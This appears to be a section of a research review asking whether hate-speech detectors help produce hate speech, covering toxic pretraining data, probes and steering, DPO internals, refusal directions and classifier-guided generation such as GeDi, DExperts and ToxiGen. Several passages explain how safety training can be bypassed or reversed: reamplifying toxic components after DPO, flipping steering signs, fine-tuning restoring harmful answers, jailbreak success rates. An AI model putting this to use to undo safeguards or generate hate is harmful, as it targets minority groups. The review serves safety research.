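For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 language models with 1.5 billion weights each, varying the training text. In one set of experiments, they used Perspective API to score the toxicity of documents in C4, a large collection of English web pages, and removed those above a chosen score. For one model, they removed the least toxic documents instead.

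They tested each model in two ways. For generation, they gave it prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection and others about gender, race and religion, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. For detection, they fine-tuned it on labelled examples of offensive or hateful text and tested it on new examples. The table gives the average change compared with a model trained on all of C4:

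| Documents left out | Text kept | Detection | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Detection accuracy and the toxicity of generated text rise and fall together, as one would expect if models learn both skills from the same training text. The model trained with only the least toxic documents removed was the best detector on all four test sets and also generated the most toxic text.

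The kind of text removed mattered, not just the amount. The stricter filters removed a lot of text, which could harm detection whatever the text was about. But leaving out the least toxic 8% of C4 raised both figures, and leaving out the most toxic 5% lowered them. The toxicity filter also removed more than insults. Documents in C4 with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as average, and Longpre and colleagues found that books, which contain a lot of strong language, also scored high for quality.

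Generation changed about ten times as much as detection, partly because the detection scores started at between 84 and 91 out of 100 and had little room to rise. The strictest filter lowered the detection score only slightly, from 91.1 to 90.2, on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, many of them hateful only by implication. The score fell much more, from 84.2 to 75.6, on the harder of two sets designed to fool detectors. Fine-tuning on labels apparently made up for most of what the models had missed in pretraining, except on the hardest examples.

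Detection and toxic generation don't always rise and fall together. In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues left out one source at a time from the Pile, a collection that includes books, code and web pages. Without Wikipedia, which is only 2% of the text, toxic generation rose by 4.2% and detection fell by 0.4%. When they left out the C4 documents that an automatic classifier rated highest for quality, toxic generation rose by 9.7% and detection fell by 0.9%. The changes in detection are small enough that another training run might reverse them, but nothing in these results suggests that a model has to get better at detecting hate to write more of it.

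The generation scores also reflect the models' tendency to write toxic text more than their ability to do so, because nobody tested how well the models trained on filtered text could write toxic continuations if someone tried to elicit them.

### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text (C4) plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of restrictions. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25%. Because every version was trained on the same amount of C4, the differences between them can't be due to a loss of clean text.

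To test detection, the researchers showed each model four worked examples, without fine-tuning it on labels, and asked whether new texts from ToxiGen were toxic. Detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose. The toxicity of the models' writing also increased, at least up to a share of 20%. On prompts from ToxiGen, the average toxicity score rose from 41.40 out of 100 with no 4chan text to 49.50 with 10%.

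Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the cause inside the models. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to test what the model represents. It multiplies each number in that activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. The list of weights, w, defines a direction in the space of possible activity. The further the activity lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the text being toxic.

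The researchers trained a separate probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the parts that carry information from one position in the text to another. With 25% 4chan text, the probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18 points). The average gain was small, but more heads had especially accurate probes, and those heads are the most useful for steering.

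To steer the models, Li and colleagues shifted the activity h of 30 heads away from toxicity at each step of writing. In simplified form,

new h = h − α · w,

where α sets the strength. The weights of the model stay the same. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better:

| Model | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, Gehman prompts | Loss |
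|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the other model. After strong steering, it was much less toxic than the other model, with a score of 2.63 compared with 19.82.

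As toxicity fell, the model also became much worse at predicting text, with its loss rising from 2.62 to 3.23. At a loss of 2.62, the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among e^2.62 ≈ 14 equally likely ones. At 3.23, it is choosing among about 25. Some of the drop in toxicity may therefore come from worse writing.

A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering, because their losses were similar (2.85 and 2.88). The 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen prompts (8.19 compared with 19.82) but slightly more toxic on prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection (14.28 compared with 13.33). So the advantage of training on 4chan data appeared on only one of the two tests, at least with medium steering.

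Preference training gave a similar result with almost no extra loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. After DPO, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 27.45 on ToxiGen prompts and 13.02 on Gehman and colleagues' prompts, compared with 38.86 and 29.67 for the model with no 4chan text. Their losses were 2.73 and 2.71, respectively. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers, without the preference step, made much less difference, and the two models scored 37.62 and 39.27 on ToxiGen prompts.

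Li and colleagues suggest that a model with little experience of toxic text has no separate place to represent it. They illustrate this with a tiny network whose hidden states hold only four numbers but have to represent 12 different sequences. The directions for these sequences inevitably overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of sequence i as

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)| over all j ≠ i,

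where v(i) is the direction for sequence i, with length 1. An entanglement of 0 would mean that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 that it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. Sequences that were rare in the training data had the highest entanglement, and it dropped as the researchers added more examples. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has read plenty of toxic text represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less damage to everything else.

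Pretraining on 4chan text makes a model better at recognising toxic text and more likely to write it, but the two skills can be separated afterwards. Steering reduces the toxic writing without changing the weights, so a developer could turn it off when the model labels text and on when the model writes. Li and colleagues didn't test detection with steering on, and steering might well make detection worse.

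Steering did not remove the ability to produce harmful text, though. For the model with 10% 4chan text, an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded on 82% of 200 harmful requests without steering and 38.5% with strong steering.

### A toxicity probe inside GPT-2

If steering away from a probe's direction makes a model write less toxic text, recognition and production must share something inside the model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for this connection in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights.

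They trained a probe on its final hidden states, using a public set of about 560,000 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe was 94% accurate on comments it had not seen. They then compared its direction with the components of the network that add information to the hidden state. In each layer, these components compute

output = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where x is the hidden state coming in. The vector kᵢ determines which hidden states activate component i, the function σ suppresses most negative values, and vᵢ is what the component adds when it is active. Adding vᵢ raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 such components in each of its 24 layers, or 98,304 in all.

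Lee and colleagues selected the 128 components whose vᵢ aligned most closely with the probe. Many promoted swear words and insults. When the researchers subtracted the probe's direction from the final hidden state, the average toxicity of GPT-2's continuations fell from 0.453 to 0.245 on prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity. They also used the probe in the opposite direction to generate toxic examples for DPO. These results support the repurposing argument, because the direction that identified toxic comments also affected how toxic the writing was.

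Training the model with DPO reduced its toxicity to 0.208, slightly lower than subtracting the probe's direction had, but hardly changed its weights. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. The components that promoted toxic words were still there, but the hidden states activated them less. When Lee and colleagues amplified the response of just seven of these components, toxicity rose again to 0.458. They conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

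Later work confirmed that DPO changes the weights very little but found that the mechanism is less localised. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They changed only the 256 components most aligned with the toxicity probe, setting their activity to its level after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B and 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The rest came from small shifts in a huge number of components, including some that push away from toxicity.

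The probes could still be used to steer the models. Yang, Sondej and colleagues trained a toxicity probe for each of the four models, with accuracy above 91%, and subtracted its direction while the model wrote. Toxicity fell by between 31% and 47%, though the models also got worse at predicting ordinary text, especially Gemma and Llama. The link between recognising toxic text and writing it is therefore not limited to GPT-2. But none of the experiments tested whether a more accurate probe would have a stronger effect.

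### Accurate detectors that steer badly

For many other subjects, a detector's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it can influence what a model writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts and two Gemma-2 chat models. For each concept, they trained several kinds of detector on 144 short examples, half of which contained the concept. They then used the same detectors to make the models include the concept in their answers to ordinary requests.

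They measured detection with AUC. For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it answered the request and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that fails on any one of them scores zero. These are averages over both models:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
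| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts and among the worst at steering. Difference in means, an even simpler method, takes the model's average activity on texts with the concept, subtracts its average activity on texts without it, and uses the result as the direction. It detected concepts about as well as the probe and steered more than twice as well.

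A probe can fail at steering because its training rewards only correct labels, whether or not the activity the probe relies on affects the model's output. Suppose that one number in the hidden state rises when a text mentions football, another raises the scores of football words, and the two rise together in the training examples. The probe can then detect football from the first number alone, but increasing that number might barely affect the next word.

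Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 had nearly the same detection score as the probe and steered more than five times as well. Its training also rewarded the model for writing text that contained the concept. A single direction can therefore work well for both detection and steering, but finding one in this comparison required training on writing. Most hate speech detectors get no such training, although those that explain their labels get some practice at writing about hate.

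Wu and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, which split a model's hidden state into thousands of separate features, each with its own direction. Researchers usually choose which feature to use from automated descriptions. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the feature that best detected each concept, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. They write that "better classification does not directly lead to better steering". This is close to a direct test of the claim that better detection means better generation, though it involved choosing among existing features, not fine-tuning a model.

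In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a reason for this. They gave two scores to each of 6,800 randomly sampled features from two Gemma-2 models. The input score measures how well the words that activate a feature match the words it promotes. The output score measures how much more likely the model is to write the promoted words when the feature is amplified.

Most features scored high on one measure and close to zero on the other, or low on both. Features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the network, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. One input feature responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model just repeat "school". Amplifying an output feature for "hair" produced fluent sentences about hair. A few features scored high on both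 measures, but they tended to promote words that often appear next to the concept, such as "lenses" for a feature about "contact".

Arad and colleagues improved steering on Wu and colleagues' test by keeping only features with high output scores. In their own runs, this filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, gains of 86% and 21%. The two- to threefold gain they report is relative to Wu and colleagues' published scores. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes Wu and colleagues' low ranking of sparse autoencoders, but the probe's results don't depend on that method.

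None of these tests was about hate speech. Many of the concepts were single words or narrow topics. Arad and colleagues' input score works only for features that respond to particular words, so it would miss a feature that recognised a polite insinuation about an ethnic group, which needs no particular words.

It is also unclear why steering with toxicity probes worked fairly well while steering with Wu and colleagues' probes did not. One possible reason is that the experiments with GPT-2 and the three larger models changed the final hidden state, which the output layer converts directly into word scores, whereas Wu and colleagues changed earlier layers. But Li and colleagues also succeeded by steering attention heads inside the network. Another possible reason is that removing a tendency may be easier than adding a subject to an answer about something else. Neither explanation has much evidence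 yet. Wu and colleagues' models could still write about the concepts, and prompting them to do so worked best of all, so anyone with a model that complies with such requests has little need for a detector's direction.

### Recognising harm, refusing and writing

Refusals make this question harder to answer, because a chat model might recognise a hateful request as harmful, refuse it, and still be able to write the text. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden states of Llama and Qwen chat models at the last token of the user's request and again slightly later, after the formatting tokens that the software adds to mark the end of the request.

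At the end of the request, the hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still looked like other harmful requests. After the formatting tokens, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the same request looked like a harmless one. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

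Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

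A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to work shallowly, by prompting words that express refusal, and that its effect depends on context. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement than that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse.

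Other results make the separation more convincing. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, the internal signal of harmfulness barely changed. A detector they built from that signal in a Qwen chat model correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. This test particularly favoured their detector, and the two were closer on others. Still, a chat model that nobody had trained as a detector already contained information that a dedicated guard model failed to use. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation and tries to make models safer by training them to link the two directions.

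This work separates recognising hate from being willing to write it, but a model that refuses may still be able to write it. Orgad and colleagues come closer to testing ability. They found that chat models need between 0.0005% and 0.001% of their weights to give harmful answers, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. After they removed those weights, the models gave far fewer harmful answers, even under several strong jailbreaks. More refusals don't fully explain the drop, because when the researchers also removed the models' ability to refuse, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text.

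The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. They largely kept their general abilities, though they followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests. Since recognition survived damage that stopped most of the harmful writing, the two skills probably don't depend on exactly the same weights.

Removing weights that Orgad and colleagues had identified using only requests for malware also substantially reduced hate speech. The models apparently lost something common to many kinds of harmful answer, rather than knowledge of slurs or stereotypes. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests that the underlying knowledge had survived.

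The separation was clearest in models with safety training. In most models that had only been pretrained, Orgad and colleagues could not reduce harmful answers as much without damaging general abilities. Recognition and writing may therefore overlap more in a detector built from a pretrained model, such as the original Llama Guard, than in one built from a chat model. Orgad and colleagues also note that the weights they removed are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient. Writing hate also requires vocabulary, grammar and knowledge of the world, and recognising it requires much of the same knowledge.

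### More reading and more labels

People can improve a detector in two ways, by changing what its base model reads or by training it on more labels. The experiments with C4 and 4chan changed the reading. The claim that better detectors make better writers is usually about the labels. In a rough linear approximation, let T be the amount of toxic text in pretraining and L the amount of training on labels. Then changes in detection, D, and in hateful output, G, are

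D = a·T + b·L
G = c·T + d·L.

Longpre and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining data, then fine-tuned every model on the same labelled data before testing detection. Li and colleagues also varied the amount of toxic text, but tested detection without any training on labels. Both experiments suggest that pretraining on more toxic text improves detection and increases hateful output. Neither shows how training on labels affects hateful output. Even if that effect were zero or negative, models pretrained on more toxic text would still detect hate better and produce it more often.

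For some detectors, d is exactly zero. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that classified comments with 94% accuracy while GPT-2's weights stayed frozen, so GPT-2 wrote exactly as it had before. The probe could influence the writing only when the researchers deliberately used it to steer GPT-2, and detectors outside the model can also be used for steering.

When label training does change the model's own weights, d could be negative if the model lost some of its ability to write, or positive if its refusals weakened. Weaker refusals may explain why OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard gave somewhat more unsafe answers about hate after fine-tuning had improved its detection. HateBERT's developers also increased T by training the model on hateful posts.

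Pretraining on hateful text can affect both detection and generation, so comparisons between detectors built from different base models could be misleading. The most accurate detector might also write the most hateful text because its base model was pretrained on more of it. Its accuracy would then be evidence about its pretraining data, but not evidence that training it on another thousand labelled examples would make it write more hate, or write it better.

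## Using a classifier to direct another model's writing

A classifier that writes badly, or can't write at all, might still help someone produce hate speech. It could pick out the hateful texts among those that another model writes, or influence that model's choice of words. Either way, the classifier affects how reliably the output is hateful or harmless, but the other model determines the quality of the writing and most of the cost.

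### What a detector contributes

Bayes' rule separates the two contributions. For any text x,

P(x | hateful) = P(hateful | x) × P(x) / P(hateful).

The left side is the probability of each text given that the output is hateful, which is what a generator of hate speech needs. On the right, P(hateful | x) is the detector's score, and P(x) is the probability that a language model writes x. P(hateful), the share of the model's output that is hateful, is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect how the texts rank. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used this rule in *Plug and Play Language Models* to control what GPT-2 wrote.

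Suppose a detector gives a fluent hateful sentence a score of 0.95 and a random string of words containing a slur a score of 0.99. The random string would rank higher on the detector's score alone. But a language model might assign the sentence a probability a billion times higher, so multiplying each text's score by its probability would put the sentence far ahead. Dathathri and colleagues warn that text optimised only for a classifier's score soon turns into "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples".

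Even a perfect detector would not improve the writing. It would score every hateful text 1 and every other text 0, so using it to direct a language model would remove the harmless texts and leave the relative probabilities of the hateful ones unchanged. If the language model writes a thousand crude insults for every piece of plausible propaganda, the combined system will too. Only a classifier that scored something besides hatefulness, such as persuasiveness, could change that ratio.

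### Detectors that score text by how likely they are to write it

Most detectors estimate P(hateful | x) directly. A generative classifier instead compares how probable the text is under two descriptions. Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, gave GPT-2 one instruction to write toxic text and another to write non-toxic text. They computed the probability that the model would write x after each instruction, multiplying the probabilities of its words, and then

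P(toxic | x) = P(x | toxic) / [P(x | toxic) + P(x | non-toxic)].

Wang and Chang say that a language model's ability to identify toxicity "stems from its own ability to generate toxicity", and they warn of dual use. Their method detects toxicity using a model of toxic writing, as the repurposing argument assumes, so the claim is true of it by construction. The claim doesn't necessarily hold for a detector that learned from labels.

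Their classifier was also poor. Its average F1 across the two labels was between 0.48 and 0.54 on three datasets, and between 0.57 and 0.60 when the prompt included unlabelled posts from the same dataset. Random guessing scored 0.50, and a list of offensive words did better than GPT-2 on one dataset. Larger versions of GPT-2 detected toxicity better. This fits the idea that writing and detection improve together, but larger models also improve at many other things. A generative classifier also needs only the ratio of the two probabilities to be right, so it could label a hateful text correctly even if the model would almost never write that text under either instruction.

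Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, came closer to testing whether training for classification improves generation. They fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 to write text of a requested class and to classify text by comparing probabilities. The loss had two parts:

loss = λ × loss on the text + (1 − λ) × loss on the label.

With λ = 1, the model learned only to write. Lower values gave more weight to classification. On three tasks involving film reviews, contradictions and question answering, more weight on classification made the model a better classifier, and the texts it wrote matched the requested class more often, but it became worse at predicting real text.

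On the contradiction task, people judged that 75.3% of the texts produced with λ = 1 matched the requested class, compared with 79.0% to 81.8% for four versions trained partly on classification. Ratings of the language barely changed. Each version produced only 300 texts, so chance could explain much of the gap, but automatic measurements on all three tasks showed a difference in the same direction.

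This is some of the best evidence that learning to classify can improve generation, but it applies to an unusual kind of detector. The model labeled text using the probabilities it assigned to that text, so correcting a wrong label also changed how it wrote. In the versions that people judged, the loss also continued to train the model to write. A detector that learns only to output "safe" or "unsafe" gets neither form of training. None of the three tasks involved hate speech.

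### Filtering finished texts

The simplest way to use an ordinary detector is to let another model write many texts and keep those that the detector flags. Let b be the share of the model's texts that are hateful, r the detector's recall, and f its false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. Then

share of flagged texts that are hateful = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

texts written per hateful text found = 1 / (rb).

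Suppose that 1% of the texts are hateful and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 are hateful, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of the 585 flagged texts, or 15%, are hateful. The table shows what changes with a more accurate detector or a model that writes hate more often:

| Hateful texts before filtering | False positive rate | Hateful texts among those flagged | Texts written per hateful text found |
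|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 15% | 111 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 65% | 111 |
| 50% | 5% | 95% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 99% | 2.2 |

Cutting false positives by a factor of ten greatly raises the share of flagged texts that are hateful, but the model still has to write 111 texts for each hateful one found. Even with a perfect detector, it would have to write 100. With a model that writes hate half the time, the number falls to about two, and the better detector adds little.

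A person could easily generate 111 short texts, so a rate of one hateful text in 100 would not stop anyone. A rate of one in 10,000 would be a bigger obstacle, because finding each hateful text would mean generating about 11,000 texts, and less than 2% of those flagged by the more accurate detector would be hateful.

Measurements from GPT-2 give an idea of realistic rates of toxic text. When Gehman and colleagues had it write from an empty prompt, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 33%, or about 1.6% per text if the texts were independent. After further training on toxic web pages, the chance rose to 93%, or about 10% per text. A detector with 90% recall would therefore find one toxic text in about every 70 from the original model and one in about every 11 from the retrained model. Retraining the model increases the number found by more than any improvement to the detector could.

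Real detectors may also do worse than those in the table. Zhang and colleagues, who built the PersonaHate system, tested Llama Guard 3 on texts written by language models and found a precision of 91.1% and a recall of 80.6%. If half of those texts were hateful, the false positive rate was about 8%. At that rate, if the writing model produced hate 1% of the time, only about 9% of flagged texts would be hateful. The detector's accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of text it classifies. Its F1 fell from 0.85 on this test to 0.56 on a set of human-written posts.

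In one experiment, filtering also helped less when the wanted text was rarer. Dathathri and colleagues had GPT-2 write several passages and kept the one with the best score. This raised the share of passages on a requested topic from 11.1% to 15.8%, and the share with a requested positive or negative tone from 19.3% to 41.5%. They attribute the larger gain to GPT-2 already writing negative sentences, for example, fairly often. The comparison is imperfect because they scored topic with a word list and tone with a trained classifier.

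### Influencing each word

A classifier can also guide another model as it writes, so that the model produces the wanted kind of text more often and there is no need to search for it afterwards. Three methods from 2019 to 2021 became standard baselines.

Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 internally by attaching a small classifier to its hidden states. Before each new word, their program calculates a small change to the stored hidden states that would raise the classifier's score and applies it. GPT-2 then generates the word. The program also keeps the predictions close to GPT-2's original ones so that the text stays fluent. The classifier had about a thousand weights for each attribute, compared with 345 million in GPT-2.

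Steering raised the share of passages on the requested topic from 11.1% to 46.9%, more than seven times the gain from choosing among finished passages. For tone, steering and choosing worked about equally well, and using both produced the requested tone in 73.7% of passages. But steering for tone without choosing afterwards lowered fluency ratings from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5.

The method of Krause and colleagues, called GeDi, changes the word probabilities and leaves the hidden states alone:

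new P(w) ∝ P(w) × P(class | text so far, w)^ω.

This is Bayes' rule applied one word at a time, with an exponent ω that strengthens the classifier's influence. An ordinary detector would be slow because it would have to score the text again with each of perhaps 20,000 possible next words. A generative classifier gives a probability to every next word under each description, so it can score them all in two passes. GeDi generated text more than 30 times as fast as the earlier method. In this role, the advantage of a detector that is also a language model is speed.

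The experiments with GeDi also showed that the guide controlled the tone, while the larger model it guided supplied nearly everything else. Krause and colleagues trained guides on film reviews and asked for continuations of book passages. When the guides wrote the continuations themselves, people judged that 55% to 65% resembled film reviews. When the guides only adjusted the word probabilities of a larger GPT-2, the share was between 2% and 16%, and the text still had the requested tone.

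*DExperts* uses two small language models as guides, one fine-tuned on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. If s(w) is the main model's score for a word, and s₊(w) and s₋(w) are the scores from the non-toxic and toxic guides, then

new score = s(w) + α × [s₊(w) − s₋(w)].

A word keeps its score if both guides give it the same probability, and becomes less likely if the toxic guide gives it a higher probability than the non-toxic guide does. For a large GPT-2, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.52 to 0.13, and guides based on the smallest GPT-2 worked about as well. Guides trained on only about 650 toxic comments and a matching amount of non-toxic text still reduced toxicity substantially.

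In the same comparison, the method of Dathathri and colleagues barely changed the figure, from 0.520 to 0.518. Gehman and colleagues had found a large improvement with a smaller GPT-2, from 0.48 to 0.17 on harmless prompts, but they drew only 10 continuations with this method, compared with 25 for the original model. Part of that improvement comes from having fewer chances to draw a toxic continuation.

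### Reversing the direction

Each method has a setting that reverses its effect. A user can raise a toxicity classifier's score instead of lowering it, swap the two classes in GeDi, or make α negative. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that "nearly the same mechanism" could produce more toxic language.

All three papers report how well their methods reduce toxicity, so the best measurements of reversing a method come from experiments on tone. *DExperts* started with prompts that GPT-2 continued positively about half the time. Changing α from 3.2 to −3.2 cut the share of positive continuations from 94% to 4%.

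The paper suggests that it is easier to turn positive text negative than the reverse. With prompts that almost always led to positive text, negative steering made 64% of the continuations negative. With prompts that always led to negative text, positive steering made only 36% positive. If toxicity works the same way, pushing a model towards toxic text could be easier than pushing it away. There is already some evidence that a classifier can push a model towards toxic text, since Lee and colleagues used a probe to make GPT-2 write toxic examples for training.

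In *DExperts*, the guides can choose only among words that are already plausible under the main model, which keeps the text fluent. This could also restrict the method on a chat model that is likely to refuse, because few of the plausible first words might lead to anything other than a refusal.

The most successful toxicity guides in that comparison were small models that had learned to write toxic and non-toxic comments, rather than ordinary detectors. They reduced toxicity more than GeDi did, with more fluent results. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that directions trained on writing steer a model better than directions trained on labels. Someone with enough hateful comments to train such a guide could also fine-tune a general-purpose model on them.

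### ToxiGen

Hate speech researchers have combined a detector with a language model to make better training data. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) wanted examples of hate without slurs, along with harmless sentences about the same groups. Detectors often misjudged both. Such examples are hard to collect, and Microsoft's account of the project for general readers, *(De)ToxiGen*, says that writing them can harm people's mental health.

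The researchers had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half from toxic prompts and half from harmless ones. About 98% contained no profanity or slurs. In a sample of 792, most annotators judged 90.5% of the statements to be written by humans.

The classifier had little to do with this. GPT-3 wrote 260,012 of the statements from prompts containing example sentences, with no detector involved. For the other 14,174, about 5%, a version of HateBERT fine-tuned for detection helped to choose the words. The program ranked candidate continuations by

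½ log P(text) + ½ log P(label | text),

which is Bayes' rule in logarithms with equal weights. The aim was to find the detector's mistakes, so the researchers used toxic prompts while favouring text that HateBERT scored as harmless, and harmless prompts while favouring text that it scored as hateful.

Annotators judged statements written from the same 125 prompts with and without HateBERT's guidance. With harmless prompts, guiding the text towards a hateful score had little effect on their judgements. They rated 92.1% of the guided statements harmless, compared with 95.2% of the unguided ones. With toxic prompts, guiding the text towards a harmless score reduced the share judged toxic from 67.7% to 40.3%.

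In this test, the detector was much better at making GPT-3's writing less toxic than more toxic. One likely reason is that a program can raise an inaccurate detector's score by exploiting its mistakes, for example by mentioning a minority in a harmless sentence. Accuracy matters here because a more accurate detector would leave fewer mistakes to exploit. The harmless example sentences in the prompts also pulled GPT-3 towards harmless text, and the sample was small, with about 60 prompts of each kind.

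The data did improve detection. Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned HateBERT and a RoBERTa detector on it and tested them on three sets of human-written posts. The table gives the AUC. The two middle columns use training sets of equal size, and the last column combines them:

| Detector and test set | Before | Prompted text | HateBERT-guided text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
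| HateBERT, Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| HateBERT, DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa, Social Bias Frames | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa, DynaHate | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Training on both kinds of text raised every score, by between 0.05 and 0.19. But the guided text was no better on average than the prompted text, and the combined set was twice as large, so the extra data may explain much of the further gain. Text generated by GPT-3 without a detector's guidance could have produced most of the benefit.

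Hartvigsen and colleagues accept that people could misuse their methods to spread machine-written hate, but argue that ignoring the possibility won't make it go away. They released their code and data.

### Later systems

More recent projects divide the work between writer and classifier in different ways. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 system, language models wrote the texts first, and a panel of judges labelled them afterwards. This produced 791,000 labelled texts about 34 identity groups, from which the researchers selected 67,000 for training. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on these raised its average F1 on four outside tests from 0.71 to 0.78. An encoder with 184 million weights reached about the same score, so the benefit to detection doesn't depend on using a model that can write.

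In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) give the classifier a larger role by using its scores to train the text generator rather than to select from its output. They argue that large language models resist writing toxic text or produce bland versions, so they use a large model only for neutral sentences. Small networks of an older type write the toxic text, after first learning to imitate real hateful posts. Training then alternates between moving their output away from the neutral sentences and raising the classifier's confidence that the output is a genuine post of the intended kind.

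Detectors trained with this data had the best average F1 on four hate speech datasets among the methods compared. This is evidence that the text is useful for training, which is a lower standard than convincing a reader. Li, Fillies and Paschke also had to design the training to stop the generators from drifting back to neutral text or repeating a narrow range of toxic content. Even here, the generators first learned to write hate speech by imitating real posts, before the classifier's scores began to adjust that ability.

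The same combination can also remove hate from text. In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), a language model rewrites hateful posts without the hate, then checks that each new version keeps the original content and is no longer toxic. Only versions that pass both checks go into the dataset, which can be used to train other models.

### Which detectors can guide a writer

The methods differ in what they need from the guide and from the model that writes:

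| Method | What guides the writing | Access needed to the writing model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Any detector's scores | Finished texts |
| Dathathri and colleagues | A small classifier trained on the writer's hidden states | Hidden states and weights |
| Krause and colleagues | A small language model trained on labelled text | Next-word probabilities |
| *DExperts* | Small language models trained on toxic and non-toxic text | Next-word scores |
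| Hartvigsen and colleagues | An ordinary detector, HateBERT | Probabilities of the 100 likeliest next words |

Filtering works with any detector that returns a score or a label, even one that is not a language model. At the time of Gehman and colleagues' tests, Perspective API used a convolutional network, an older design that could only score text. HateBERT is an encoder. In *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (2024), controlling a new attribute takes only a logistic regression classifier, one of the simplest kinds. The scores from OpenAI's private moderation classifier would also be enough for filtering.

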